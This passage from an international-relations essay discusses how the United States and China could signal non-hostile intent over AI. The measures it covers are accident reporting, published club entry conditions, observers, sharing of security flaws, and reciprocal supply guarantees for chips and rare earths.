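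The first use of an accident-reporting channel would also give some evidence that the sender is not hostile. Reporting a serious accident exposes a weakness and invites criticism, so a government that was planning to exploit its rival would probably keep quiet. If 60% of security seekers and 20% of greedy states would report such an accident, a rival that saw a 40% chance that the sender was greedy would lower its estimate to 18% after a report. But a greedy government might also invent an accident to cover a deliberate attack, so the channel would work better if the sender included technical evidence that the other side could check.

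Washington's actions that month sent the opposite signal. The rule on remote access to chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The H200 sales might have been a more convincing gesture, because better chips make a rival stronger. But The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, China had ordered few of them. If so, the United States gave up little by offering them.

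### Making a club less threatening

The same test applies to a club's rules. Members give up little by publishing entry conditions if they can still reject a rival that meets them. The conditions are more convincing if a neutral body decides who qualifies, or if the club has already admitted a state that some members wanted to keep out. Members then give up the power to exclude a competitor, and a greedy club values that power more than a club that only wants safe partners does.

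Admitting observers is a less demanding measure. Pax Silica could let Chinese officials attend a working group on the security of ports or power supplies, and WAICO could do the same for American officials. This might correct false beliefs about what the members discuss, but it would be less useful for revealing hostile aims, because members could still hold sensitive conversations in private.

Sharing safety findings can be a stronger signal, especially when a club's AI model finds flaws in widely used software. A security seeker loses very little by telling everyone how to repair a flaw, and may even benefit because its own systems run the same software, while a greedy state would give up a weapon. One disclosure is weak evidence because the club may be withholding other flaws. An outsider would gain confidence if the club kept reporting flaws for years and the outsider's own experts rarely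 found any that the club had not reported.

A supply guarantee would address the fear that Copeland describes. In the earlier example, a state that saw only a 30% chance of continued trade expected slightly more from war than from peace. A guarantee that raised the chance to 60% would make peace worth 100 units, against 95 for war, so the state would no longer have a reason to fight.

The buyer would need a reason to believe the guarantee. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* suggests one. If firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate, a leader who breaks the deal will hurt them. A peaceful leader can then show good intentions simply by announcing them. For example, American chip companies could build production lines for Chinese customers because of a ten-year agreement. The US government would then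 harm its own industry if it stopped the sales, although it has accepted such losses before.

China could offer a matching guarantee for rare earths, with each side delivering in instalments and stopping if the other did. Neither would have to trust the other with more than one instalment at a time. This would also preserve the mutual dependence that has probably helped sustain the truce. Washington would find it easier to guarantee older chips than the newest ones, but older chips would do less to reassure a government that expects security to depend on the most advanced AI.
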